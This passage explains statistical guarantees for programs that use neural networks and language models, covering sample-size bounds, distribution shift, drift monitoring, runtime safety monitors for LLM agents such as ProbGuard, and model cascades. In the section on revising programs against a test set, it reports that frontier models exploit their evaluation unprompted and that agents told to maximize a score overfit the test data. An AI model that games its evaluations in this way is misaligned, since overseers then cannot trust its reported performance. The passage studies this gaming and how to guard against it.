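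StatCoder's search for the best division of ε uses half of its labelled data in this way. Bastani made the halves equal because the threshold algorithm is sensitive to the number of examples. But his search considers few options, so the union bound might have worked slightly better. For example, a program with two components that each make three calls has only seven different divisions. With 2,500 images, an equal division of ε lets each component make about 11 errors, or 0.44%. If StatCoder used all 5,000 images for both the search and the final thresholds and divided δ by seven, it could allow each component about 24 errors, or 0.48%.

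### Giving likely programs a larger share of δ

The union bound doesn't require equal shares. A team can give each program f its own weight p(f), as long as the weights add up to at most 1, and allow it a false-pass probability of δ × p(f). These probabilities still add up to at most δ. A program with a failure rate above ε gets through n cases with probability at most e^(−εn), and setting this equal to δ × p(f) gives

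failure rate of f ≤ [ ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ) ] ÷ n

for every program that makes no mistake on the sample.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) takes the weights from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of text) given the ones before it, and the product is the weight of the whole program. If a program has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its weight is about 1 in 70,000, and a 5% limit on the failure rate takes 284 cases. With a probability of 0.5 per token, it would take 754. If every string of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 were equally likely, it would take about 11,600.

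Unequal weights thus require the fewest labelled cases when someone can guess roughly what the winning program will look like. A wrong guess only raises the number of cases needed, whereas a wrong prior in a Bayesian analysis can make the conclusion false. The team does have to fix the weights before using the labelled sample. If the prompt to the language model includes cases from that sample, the weights depend on the sample and the proof no longer works.

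### Infinitely many candidates

A sketch whose holes take real numbers has infinitely many completions, so M is infinite. But many of them behave identically on any given sample. The VC dimension measures how varied their behaviour can be. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the completions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, in *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (2017), apply this idea to sketches. Their example is a toy hiring program that accepts applicants from universities ranked 1 to 10. Minority applicants in the example tend to come from lower-ranked universities, so the program hires them at about 0.6 times the rate of others, and the requirement is more than 0.8. The sketch leaves both ends of the range blank:

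```
hire(rank) = ?? ≤ rank ≤ ??
```

With two applicants of different rank, some range accepts both, neither or either one alone. With three, no range accepts the outer two and rejects the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2. For a family with VC dimension k, their sample size is

n ≥ [ 4 log₂(2/δ) + 8k log₂(13/ε) ] ÷ ε

which is 2,993 for this sketch at ε = δ = 0.05.

Their algorithm, DIGITS, draws a sample of applicants, considers every way to divide them into accepted and rejected, and looks for a program that matches each division. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the programs it finds will differ from the best repair on at most a fraction ε of applicants. The best repair must also be robust, meaning that all programs sufficiently close to it satisfy the requirement too. DIGITS then calculates each program's hiring rates from a formula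 for the distribution of applicants, which the user supplies. This calculation isn't possible for photographs, because nobody has a formula for their distribution. In *Efficient Synthesis with Probabilistic Constraints*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) made this approach more efficient and also used it to synthesize controllers.

For sketches like this one, the VC formula often requires more cases than the finite-candidate bound. A computer stores each number in at most 64 bits or so, so there are at most 2¹²⁸ ways to fill two holes, and the finite-candidate bound covers all of them with 1,789 cases. The VC bound requires fewer cases for programs that are long to write down but can behave in only a few different ways.

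### Testing candidates in order

Statisticians call this problem multiple testing, and *Learn then Test* applies their methods to trained models. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the setting breaks the limit, and it looks for settings where this hypothesis can be rejected using the data. Dividing δ equally among the settings is called the Bonferroni correction, which is another use of the union bound.

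A user who has a good idea of which settings are safest can avoid the correction. The user fixes an order in advance, tests the settings one at a time at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. Every setting that passed before then counts as safe. The procedure can make a false claim only if the first bad setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Later settings don't add to this probability, because the procedure reaches them only if that false pass has already happened. The test level stays at δ even with a thousand settings, but if the order is poor, an early failure can end the search before it reaches a useful setting.

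A user who is less sure can start at several points in the order and divide δ among them. A more general version arranges the settings in a graph, and when one passes, its share of δ moves to its neighbours. *Learn then Test* tried this on a program with two thresholds, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for choosing a set of labels for the rest. The method chose from about a million pairs of thresholds using 8,000 images. At δ = 10%, the chosen pair broke a limit in about 10% of repeated trials, close to the most that δ allows. The paper also found that a bound covering all settings at once performed poorly in practice, because it guarantees more than the user needs.

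If a program must satisfy two limits, δ doesn't need to be divided further. The program has to pass a separate test for each limit. A bad program violates at least one limit, and it passes that limit's test with probability at most δ.

### Why the error rate among answers needs a correction

A program with only one threshold can still face the selection problem if the user wants to limit the error rate among its answers. Suppose a model is confidently wrong about a few trick questions:

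| Inputs, most confident first | Error rate in this group | Error among answers if the program stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 8% | 8.0% |
| Next 40% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Next 30% | 6% | 4.3% |
| Last 20% | 20% | 7.4% |

With a limit of 5%, the program is safe if it answers 50% or 80% of inputs, and unsafe if it answers 10% or all of them. No single critical value separates safe thresholds from unsafe ones, so the argument that thresholds don't need the correction doesn't apply.

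Testing in order from the strictest threshold would stop at once in this example. Starting from 20 points along the range would work better, but would require 117 answered cases without an error instead of 59. A Bonferroni correction over 1,001 thresholds would require 194. With a sample of 5,000, dividing δ by 13, the number of steps in the binary search in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, would require 109, and dividing it by the number of thresholds that the search could have reached would require 225. These figures count only answered cases, so a program that answers half of its inputs needs twice as many labels.

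Very strict thresholds are also a problem because few cases pass them. *Learn then Test* used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to limit the error among answers to 15%, and left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. With enough data, though, guarantees can still be useful after the correction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reports an ImageNet classifier that answers almost 60% of the time, with an error rate guaranteed to be at most 2% at 99.9% confidence. An answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

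### Programs that misunderstand the user

All these corrections assume that the labelled sample records what the user wants. StatCoder's sample labels only the digit in each image, and the program is synthesized from five separate examples. If several programs of minimum depth fit all five examples, the synthesizer chooses one arbitrarily.

Suppose the user wants the largest digit in a list, and all five example lists are in ascending order. A program that returns the last digit fits them equally well. If StatCoder chose that program, it would guarantee only that the program rarely misreports the last digit. On random lists of three digits, the last digit is the largest only 38.5% of the time, so the user would get the wrong answer on more than 60% of such lists even though the guarantee held.

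Five examples are weak evidence of what the user intended. Even if they were random draws from real use, five correct answers would support only an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate of a program fixed in advance, and 86% for one chosen from 1,000. To cover both kinds of error, the user can supply the intended final answers for another 59 inputs and test the finished program on them.

Asking the user well-chosen questions may take less effort. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SmartLabel, a tool that does this for programs with neural networks. A misread input can make a synthesizer throw away the right program. In the paper's example, a user wants to count the transactions above five dollars in a handwritten ledger with four entries: a 3, a digit that could be 0 or 8, one that could be 6 or 9, and a 7. The user reads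 the second digit as 0 and says the answer is 2. If the network reads it as 8, the right program returns 3, so the synthesizer rejects that program.

SmartLabel instead lets the network return a set of possible digits, here {0, 8}. The right program then returns {2, 3}, which includes the user's answer, so SmartLabel keeps it. It also keeps many wrong programs, such as one that counts the digits below 4. SmartLabel therefore asks the user to label an image or to give the right output for another input, and removes the programs that no longer fit. It picks the question whose least helpful answer removes the most programs. With four candidates left, asking about the second digit removes one of them if the answer is 0 and two if it is 8, while asking about the third might remove none. SmartLabel stops asking when all the remaining programs are equivalent.

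SmartLabel found the intended program on 98% of 112 benchmarks, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods, which treated the network's readings as correct, succeeded on at most 65%. The 98% is a benchmark result, not a guarantee for a new task. The method relies on the user answering correctly, the tool being able to write the intended program, and the sets containing the true labels, which they do only with high probability.

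Chan and Cotterell choose among Python programs without neural networks by asking the user questions. Their method keeps a weighted set of programs from a language model and asks for the correct output on the input it expects to separate them best. It stops when a group of programs that give the same outputs on a fixed set of test inputs has more than half of the total weight. On the benchmark CodeARC, accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher than for a language model alone. The user has to label only some of the test inputs, but the bound on the failure rate then holds only if the method chose the right group. It can choose a wrong group if the language model gave that group more weight from the start. Chan and Cotterell find that poorly calibrated weights limit accuracy.

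### Revising a program against the same test set

Today a language model often writes a program, sees its score on a test set, and rewrites it. Each version depends on the scores of earlier ones, and therefore on the test sample, so the list of candidates is not fixed in advance. The scores can also reveal the test answers. If changing a program's answer on a single yes-or-no case raises the score, the new answer must be right. Repeating this for every case produces a perfect score without any improvement on new inputs. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) shows that frontier language models searching for programs exploit their evaluation even when nobody prompts them to.

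The finite-candidate bound can handle revisions if the feedback is limited. Suppose the model receives only a pass or fail result for each version. The number of possible feedback histories then doubles each round. If everything else that influences the model is independent of the test set, each history determines the next version. Over 50 rounds there are fewer than 2⁵⁰ possible versions, and the union bound covers them all with 735 test cases at ε = δ = 0.05. Fifty programs written in advance would need only 135. If the model received the exact number of failures after each round, the same counting would require about 8,700.

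*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the number of possible histories further. Its method gives one bit of feedback, whether the new version beats the best so far, and stops after a fixed number of improvements. With 50 rounds, about 14 million possible histories lead to a seventh improvement, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. With 5,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the measured error is then within 2.4 percentage points of the true error for the first version and within 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

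The worst case also seems to be rare in ordinary use. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, and agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well as those that saw full scores. In another experiment, a fresh agent could largely match a model's performance from a 32-token description, which is too short to hold much detail about the test set. The formal bound for such a description is still weak, allowing a gap of about 20 points between test-set and true performance with 5,000 cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But when the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximize the score by any means, 38 of 102 versions scored more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data.

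Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, certify a different claim, that each accepted revision is better than the version it replaces. Their method, REUSE, compares the two versions only on test cases where exactly one of them is right. If the new version were no better, it would win at most half of these cases on average. The evidence required grows with the number of possible revision histories. Suppose the language model proposes eight revisions per round and the method uses its entire 5% error allowance on these comparisons. A revision that never loses must then win 10 cases to be accepted in the first round, and 68 in round 100 if five revisions have already been accepted.

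In the REUSE experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, spent 200 rounds revising a classifier for types of forest cover. Under the other acceptance rules tested, up to 20.7% of accepted revisions were not real improvements, as measured on 50,000 separate examples. Under REUSE, all accepted revisions were real improvements by the same measure, and the final classifiers came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. This is a strong result, but it comes from one dataset and a model that is weak by current standards. The guarantee also requires a test set that played no part in development, and a public benchmark may already be in the language model's training data.

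If the team can get fresh labels, it doesn't need any of this accounting. It can give the language model every score during the revisions, then test the last version once on 59 new cases.

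## When the test data do not match the data in use

Testing the final program on 59 new cases guards against choosing a program that got lucky on earlier ones. But every bound so far, including the one from this test, assumes that the labelled cases are i.i.d. draws from the distribution of inputs in use. This assumption combines several conditions, and a team can meet most of them but still break one.

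If all the conditions hold, a program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 4.8% chance of passing the smallest test, which has 59 cases, without a failure. If a condition is broken, either that chance rises or the 5% limit applies to something the user didn't ask about.

### The conditions behind i.i.d.

Test cases have to be independent of each other. Suppose the people counter's test images are 60 video frames, ten from each of six clips, and the detector either handles a whole clip or fails on all of it. A detector that fails on 5% of clips passes all six with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%. The observed failure rate is still right on average, but the stated confidence is far too high, because the 60 frames provide only as much information as six independent cases. With one frame from each of 59 separate clips, the probability that such a detector passes every test would return to 4.8%.

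The guarantee depends on correct labels. If the labels are wrong on at most a fraction η of inputs, and the program disagrees with them on at most a fraction ε, then by the union bound the program is wrong on at most ε + η, because every true error is either a disagreement with the label or a mistake in the label. Label errors can do more damage to a conditional guarantee, such as a bound on the miss rate among images that contain people, because the labeller and the detector are both more likely to miss a person who is hard to see. Suppose a labeller overlooks 30 of 1,000 images with people, so those 30 are left out of the sample used to measure the miss rate. If the detector misses all 30, along with 5% of the other 970, its measured miss rate is 5% but its true miss rate is 7.9%.

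The component must not have trained on the test cases. If 30 of the 59 images also appeared in the detector's training data, and it has memorized them, only the other 29 test how well it detects new people. A detector that misses 5% of new people would then pass 23% of the time.

The guarantee also requires the component to stay the same. Suppose the supplier of the person detector releases a version that ranks images as before but halves their scores. The counter still accepts images that score at least 0.31, equivalent to an old score of 0.62, so it misses everyone whose image used to score between 0.31 and 0.62. A better detector can also break the guarantee if it gives people lower scores.

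The team can repair the counter after an update without new labels. The labels describe the images, so the team can run the new detector on the old images and set the threshold again, provided that the new version didn't train on them. If the detector changes every month and the team wants all twelve guarantees in a year to hold together, it can divide δ by twelve, which raises the smallest sample from 59 cases to 107. Programs that act on the world are harder to recheck, because a new model would have taken different actions and met different situations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents that run on language models, therefore requires fresh runs after every model update.

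### How far a shift can move the limit

The remaining condition is that the test cases and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. When they don't, statisticians call it distribution shift. A small shift loosens the limit by a small amount, and two inequalities show how much.

Let r be the largest factor by which any input, together with its right answer, becomes more likely in use than it was in testing. Then

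failure rate in use ≤ r × ε

because even if every failing input becomes r times as likely, the total can only grow by a factor of r. If no input becomes more than 3 times as likely, a 5% limit becomes a limit of 15%.

The program can reach that limit. Suppose 20% of the test images were taken at night, and the program fails on a quarter of those and none of the daytime ones. Its failure rate is 5%. If the building later uses its cameras more at night, so that 60% of the images are taken then, the failure rate rises to 15%. A team that expects such a change can plan for it by setting ε to 1.67% at the start, which requires 179 error-free cases instead of 59.

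The other inequality uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

failure rate in use ≤ ε + d

The inequality that uses d is more helpful when the program starts to receive a new kind of input. Suppose the owner adds a camera that supplies 10% of the images, and its images are unlike any in the sample. Some images are now infinitely more likely than before, so r is infinite and its inequality gives no useful limit. But d is at most 10%, so the failure rate is at most 15%. In the night example, d is 40%, which gives a limit of 45%, three times the true rate. Both inequalities are valid, so the user can take whichever gives the lower figure.

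Neither changes δ, because the looser limit holds whenever the original one does. But the user can't get r or d from the labelled sample alone, and needs other information, which might be opening hours or a list of cameras.

When an adversary chooses the inputs, r has no upper limit. A 5% limit allows failures on one input in twenty, and someone who finds one of those inputs can send it repeatedly, which makes the failure rate 100%. At a true rate of 5%, finding one takes about 20 random attempts. A rate of one in a million requires more attempts, but an attacker can automate them, or study the network and search far more efficiently. A sample of ordinary inputs can't address this problem, but worst-case robustness proofs, which cover every small change to an input, address part of it.

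### Reweighting the labelled sample

A team that knows how its inputs have changed can do better than multiply the old limit by r. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee, Bastani and a colleague, 2021) extends Bastani's threshold algorithm to set a threshold for the new conditions using labels from the old ones. We write p(x) for the probability of an input x in the labelled sample's distribution and q(x) for its probability in use.

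1. Give each labelled input the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), called its importance weight.
2. Find a number b that no weight exceeds.
3. Keep each labelled input with probability w(x)/b, decided by a random draw, and discard the rest.
4. Run the usual threshold algorithm on the inputs that remain.

This procedure is called rejection sampling. The remaining inputs are independent draws from the new distribution, so the original proof applies to them unchanged.

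In the night example, night images have a weight of 3 and day images a weight of 0.5, so b is 3. From 1,000 labelled images, the algorithm keeps all 200 night images and about a sixth of the 800 day images. That leaves about 333, of which 60% are night images, the same share as in use. In general, a sample of m images shrinks to about m/b. At ε = δ = 0.05, the algorithm could allow 38 errors in the full 1,000 (3.8%) but only 9 in 333 (2.7%), so the threshold has to be somewhat more lenient. If b were 100, about ten images would remain, too few for any threshold to qualify except one that accepts everything.

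The method assumes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input doesn't. Every kind of input in use must also have had some chance of appearing in the old sample, or b is infinite. Finally, the weights must be known. If they aren't, Park and colleagues estimate an interval for each weight from unlabelled inputs, drawn both from the old distribution and from the one in use, and choose a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights inside the intervals. The small probability that the intervals are wrong adds to δ, and the estimates are guaranteed only if the two distributions are sufficiently smooth.

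*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a variant that uses one part of the data to estimate the weights and the other for rejection sampling, then corrects for error in the estimated weights. The variant's final step uses a normal approximation, so the guarantee is only approximate in a finite sample.

Park and colleagues tested their method on nine shifts built from ImageNet and DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. The programs return a set of labels, and an error is a set that leaves out the true one. The method kept the error rate within the 10% limit on all nine shifts. The older threshold algorithm, which ignores the shift, and an earlier reweighting method each exceeded the limit on at least one. The reweighting method's failure is less surprising, because it was designed for a weaker guarantee that holds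 on average over samples. Some of the test images had been altered by a standard attack on image classifiers. The guarantee could cover them because the researchers had unlabelled examples of that attack's output, which they would not have for a new attack.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts rejection sampling to the reverse case, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. It uses one weight per class instead of one per input. If only this mix changes, the people counter's implication guarantee is affected. For example, if the share of images with people rises from 1% to 50%, the failure rate over all images could rise fiftyfold. The conditional guarantee still holds because it covers only images with people, and those look the same as before.

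### Monitoring a program in use

Reweighting can't help with a change that nobody noticed. Bastani therefore suggests monitoring the program while it runs. The monitor collects labelled examples from actual use and, once it has at least N, repeats the exact binomial test or sets the thresholds again. It can repeat this after every K further examples, and it can discard old examples so that they don't hide a recent change.

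The test needs labels for new inputs because repeating it on the original sample would give the same result even if the inputs in use had changed. The source of these labels depends on the program. For warfarin dosing, doctors adjust the dose over time, so the right dose eventually becomes known for every patient. For other programs, the team may have to pay people to label a small fraction of the inputs.

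In Bastani's car finder, a fast network screens images for a slower, more accurate one. The monitor gets its labels automatically by running the slow network on about one image in 100 and comparing the two networks' results. Gathering evidence this way can still be slow, because only images in which the slow network finds a car are useful. If those make up 1% of the total, collecting 59 takes about 590,000 images. The check also measures agreement with the slow network, so it can't detect a car that both networks miss.

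To test the monitor, Bastani imagined that the images labelled as cars changed from passenger cars to bikes, including motorbikes. The check confirmed that the program found enough of the passenger cars and ran fast enough on them, but for bikes it confirmed only the speed. The average running time had improved because the fast network was wrongly rejecting many images that the slow network would have examined. A team that monitored only speed would have seen the improvement but not the errors behind it.

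His other test used the warfarin program, which recommends "medium" unless it is confident that a patient needs a low or high dose. Bastani trained the model and set the thresholds using data from the 2,969 non-Hispanic White patients. The program passed the check on patients from that group but failed it on the 2,559 Black, Hispanic and Asian patients in the data set.

Too few labels can also cause a rejection, but that seems an unlikely explanation here. When Bastani checked a sound warfarin program, 1,500 test cases were too few but 2,000 were enough, and there are 2,559 of these patients. He reports only the rejection, not an error rate for these patients, so the size of the problem is unknown.

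Importance weights couldn't have fixed this program. If the patient data include ethnicity, the new patients could not have appeared in the original sample, so b is infinite. If the data leave it out, two patients with identical records may need different doses for reasons that differ between the groups, so the same input no longer has one correct answer. The practical remedy is to include patients from every group in the sample, preferably with a separate guarantee for each group.

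### Repeated checks

Good programs often fail the exact test, so a monitor that requires new proof of safety at every check would raise many false alarms. It makes sense to use a different test, which raises an alarm only when the data show that the failure rate is *above* the limit.

Repeating that test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each weekly test uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 52 tests is 93%. Bastani's monitor can run after every new example, and his description includes no correction for repeated testing.

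Dividing the 5% among all the planned checks would be valid but wasteful, because consecutive checks share most of their data and so tend to make the same mistakes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) avoids the division by using martingales, which are mathematical models of fair bets. A simple version shows the idea. The monitor starts with one imaginary pound and stakes it on the claim that the program fails on more than 5% of inputs:

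- after a failure, it doubles its money;
- after a success, it keeps 94.7% (0.90 ÷ 0.95).

If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. If the rate is lower, the monitor loses money on average. A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one pound into twenty. So if the monitor sounds an alarm when it reaches twenty pounds, the chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 5%, even if someone checks the balance after every input for years.

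If the failure rate is 10% from the start, an alarm takes roughly 160 labelled cases. At 20% it takes about 35. But a long period with few failures runs down the test's betting money, so a later rise takes longer to detect. After 1,000 cases with a 2% failure rate, a jump to 20% takes about 440 cases to detect. Tests that compare the average error since deployment with a limit have a similar delay, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses an average of this kind. Restarting the test with one pound every month would speed up detection, but each restart has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

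These methods test for harmful shifts, which are shifts that raise the error rate. A monitor that compares only the inputs would raise an alarm when a camera gets a new lens, even if the program still worked.

Still, labels may be too slow or expensive to obtain. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a monitor that works without them. It estimates from each input how likely the model is to be wrong, and raises an alarm when too many of these estimates exceed a set level. No monitor without labels can detect a shift that changes the right answers but not the inputs, as when doctors revise the definition of a disease, because the data it receives stay the same. *Prediction-powered* methods are a compromise that replaces most of the labels with a model's predictions and uses a small number of true labels to correct the bias in those predictions.

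### Agents whose steps depend on earlier steps

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. One early mistake, such as opening the wrong file, can make every later step wrong, so 60 steps from three runs are far from independent.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that standard PAC theory is "not directly applicable" to such agents. They propose three layers of safety checks, which check the plan against the user's instructions and policies, then the state of the environment, then the physical execution. Certifying the system requires estimating how often each layer works correctly, but every step depends on the context before it, which violates the theory's independence assumption. The same instruction can also lead to different plans on different occasions, which they take as a sign that the distribution is changing.

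That last argument is wrong because results can vary without any change in the distribution they come from. Throws of a die give different results but are still i.i.d. Likewise, if the model, its settings and the starting situation stay the same, repeated runs are independent draws from one distribution, however much they differ. Nazeri and colleagues relied on this when they sampled many replies to a single prompt.

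The steps in a run can depend on each other in any way, just as the images in a list can, if the user treats the whole run as one case. The tester draws a task at random from real requests, resets the environment, lets the agent finish, and records whether the run was safe. If 59 independent runs produce no failure, the user can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs are unsafe.

The tester can also use the same runs to certify the three layers separately. The tester counts how often the first layer succeeds, then how often the second succeeds in those runs, and so on. Splitting both ε and δ equally among the layers raises the minimum number of runs from 59 to 244. Bounds that count runs therefore still hold when the steps depend on each other, unlike bounds that count steps.

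Sampling whole runs has limits, though. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its runs are not independent, so the tester has to erase the notes between runs or treat a longer period as one case. Websites also change between runs, and other people may react to what the agent did last time. An agent that works for months without a natural end hardly has separate runs. Testing long runs also takes a lot of computation, since 59 runs of 200 steps take 11,800 steps and yield only 59 results.

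When runs can't be separated, Bensalem and colleagues suggest using bounds that still hold when runs are dependent, including some built on martingales. They acknowledge that nobody has yet extended these bounds to layered agents with runs of varying length. A bound on how often runs are unsafe also doesn't help anyone decide during a run whether to stop the agent.

### ProbGuard's learned Markov chain

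*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates, at each step, the probability that the rest of an agent's run will stay safe. The monitor reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts that an expert has chosen. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state.

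ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", so it estimates the probability of that move at about 17%. The states and probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard tool uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. If that probability is below a threshold such as 0.9, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

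Its PAC guarantee uses ε as a margin of error, whereas the earlier guarantees used it as a limit on failures. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. The guarantee assumes that the real agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. In the stove example, a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, although the second is much closer to breaking the rule. More data wouldn't remove errors from a poor choice of states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover them.

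The i.i.d. conditions also apply to ProbGuard. By default, it samples its inputs uniformly instead of from real use. It also learns its chain from runs without a monitor, so once it starts adding warnings to the prompt, the agent may no longer behave as the chain predicts.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the driving tests would need between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for the weaker of two available guarantees. The lower figure is the number of independent runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate a single probability to within 0.1. Using the chain therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for the overall estimate, but it also gives an estimate for every state along the way. The household tests would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for the stronger guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs for each scenario or task, and say that this is too few to certify anything. Their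 results are evidence about how a monitor performs in practice, but they carry no PAC guarantee.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Halts if the estimate is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Halts if it is below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Halts if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
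| Warns the agent if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The last column assumes that no run was both unsafe and completed, which is consistent with the figures for runs without a monitor. Halting a run is a form of abstention, and the strictest setting abstained on 87% of runs. Of the runs it stopped too late or never stopped, a fifth were unsafe, compared with two fifths without a monitor. Warning the agent instead of halting it did nearly as well, with 23% unsafe, and preserved most of the completed tasks.

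In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time ranged from a hundredth of a second to nearly 16 seconds, and the monitor raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest average to almost 39 seconds, but the monitor then also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

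## Model cascades and database queries that call language models

A model cascade runs a fast model on every input and calls a slower one only when the fast model's output isn't enough to decide the answer. Bastani's car finder is an early cascade with a guarantee. Its fast network is AlexNet, which classifies about 57% of ImageNet images correctly, and its slow network is ResNet-152, which classifies about 88% correctly. To find one category, such as dogs, the program runs AlexNet first. If AlexNet's score for that category is too low, the program answers "no". Otherwise it runs ResNet and returns that answer.

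ResNet alone took 82.6 minutes to find the dogs in the test images. Running AlexNet first cut this to 13.8 minutes, and Bastani reports no loss of precision (the share of accepted images that really show a dog) or recall (the share of dogs found). The time couldn't have fallen much further, because about 13% of the images show dogs and ResNet has to process nearly all of those, which takes about ten minutes.

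The usual algorithm sets AlexNet's threshold, using ResNet's answers in place of human labels, as in the monitoring check. AlexNet must forward at least 95% of the images that ResNet would accept. The requirement leaves out dogs that ResNet would reject, because forwarding them wouldn't change the final result.

### A cascade over a table

Suppose a lawyer has 10,000 court opinions and wants those that reverse a lower court's ruling. A large language model could read them all, but a small one is far cheaper. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, put the price of GPT-4o at more than 15 times that of GPT-4o-mini. A cascade would process the opinions like this:

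1. The cheap model reads every opinion and returns an answer with a confidence score, usually the probability it gave to that answer.
2. The system draws a random sample of opinions and runs the expensive model on them.
3. It compares the two models' answers on the sample and chooses a threshold above which they agree often enough.
4. It keeps the cheap model's answers above the threshold and sends the other opinions to the expensive model.

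Database researchers call the cheap model the proxy and the expensive one the oracle, although the oracle can be wrong. The user chooses δ and a target T for one of three measures:

- **Accuracy:** the share of all rows on which the cascade gives the expensive model's answer.
- **Precision:** the share of the rows returned by the cascade that the expensive model would also return.
- **Recall:** the share of the rows the expensive model would return that the cascade returns too.

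The guarantee is then

Pr over the sample [ measure ≥ T ] ≥ 1 − δ

so T plays the part of 1 − ε.

### Agreement with a model that is sometimes wrong

None of these targets limits how often the answers are wrong. Suppose the expensive model is wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 opinions, and the cascade agrees with it on 95%. On a yes-or-no question, each of the 500 disagreements either introduces an error or corrects one. The cascade's error rate can therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 500 correct errors, to 15%, if all 500 introduce them. If the disagreements are spread evenly over the expensive model's right and wrong answers, 450 introduce errors and 50 correct them, so the error rate is 14%.

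Recall has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 opinions reverse a ruling, and the expensive model returns 1,000 opinions, 900 of which are right. A cascade with 90% recall, measured against that model's output, may leave out 100 of the opinions the model returned. If all 100 are right, the lawyer gets only 800 of the 1,000 relevant opinions.

Expensive models can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, had two mid-sized models decide whether each of 489 contracts contains a promise not to challenge or sue over intellectual property rights. Gemma 4 12B answered yes for 47% of the contracts and Qwen 3.6 27B for 19%. They therefore disagree on at least 28% of the contracts, and at least one of them is wrong on at least 14%. Yet each model was treated as correct in its own set of tests, and a cascade could match either one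 closely. To limit the error rate itself, someone has to label a random sample of the cascade's final answers by hand and apply the exact binomial test.

### Sampling from a fixed table

The weaker claim rests on assumptions that hold almost by construction. In most uses of a PAC guarantee, the labelled sample has to represent inputs that the program hasn't received yet. A query runs over a table that already exists, so the system can draw a random sample from the rows it will process. The rows don't have to be independent of each other, because random draws from them are independent draws from the right distribution even if the table holds ten near-copies of every opinion. The expensive model's outputs are correct labels by definition, and the system can get another at any time by calling that model.

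A finite table requires slightly fewer labels than an unlimited supply of inputs, as long as the system never draws the same row twice. At ε = δ = 0.05, a table of 1,000 rows requires 56 sampled rows without a disagreement, instead of 59. The system can also sample some rows more heavily than others and correct for this with weights. These weights are exact because the system sets the sampling probabilities itself, whereas a team usually has to estimate the weights that correct for a distribution shift.

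The guarantee holds only if the expensive model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same row, which language models don't always do, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The guarantee also covers only the table from which the system sampled. Hou and colleagues point out that it may fail once someone adds rows, though a change in the cheap model's scores can warn of this at no extra cost.

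### SUPG and LOTUS

Early filters that used fast models gave no guarantees. In the 2020 paper that introduced SUPG, Kang and colleagues found that some of these filters delivered a precision below 65% when the user had asked for 90%. With SUPG, the user specifies a fixed number of calls to the slow model and a target for either precision or recall, and the algorithm sets a single threshold.

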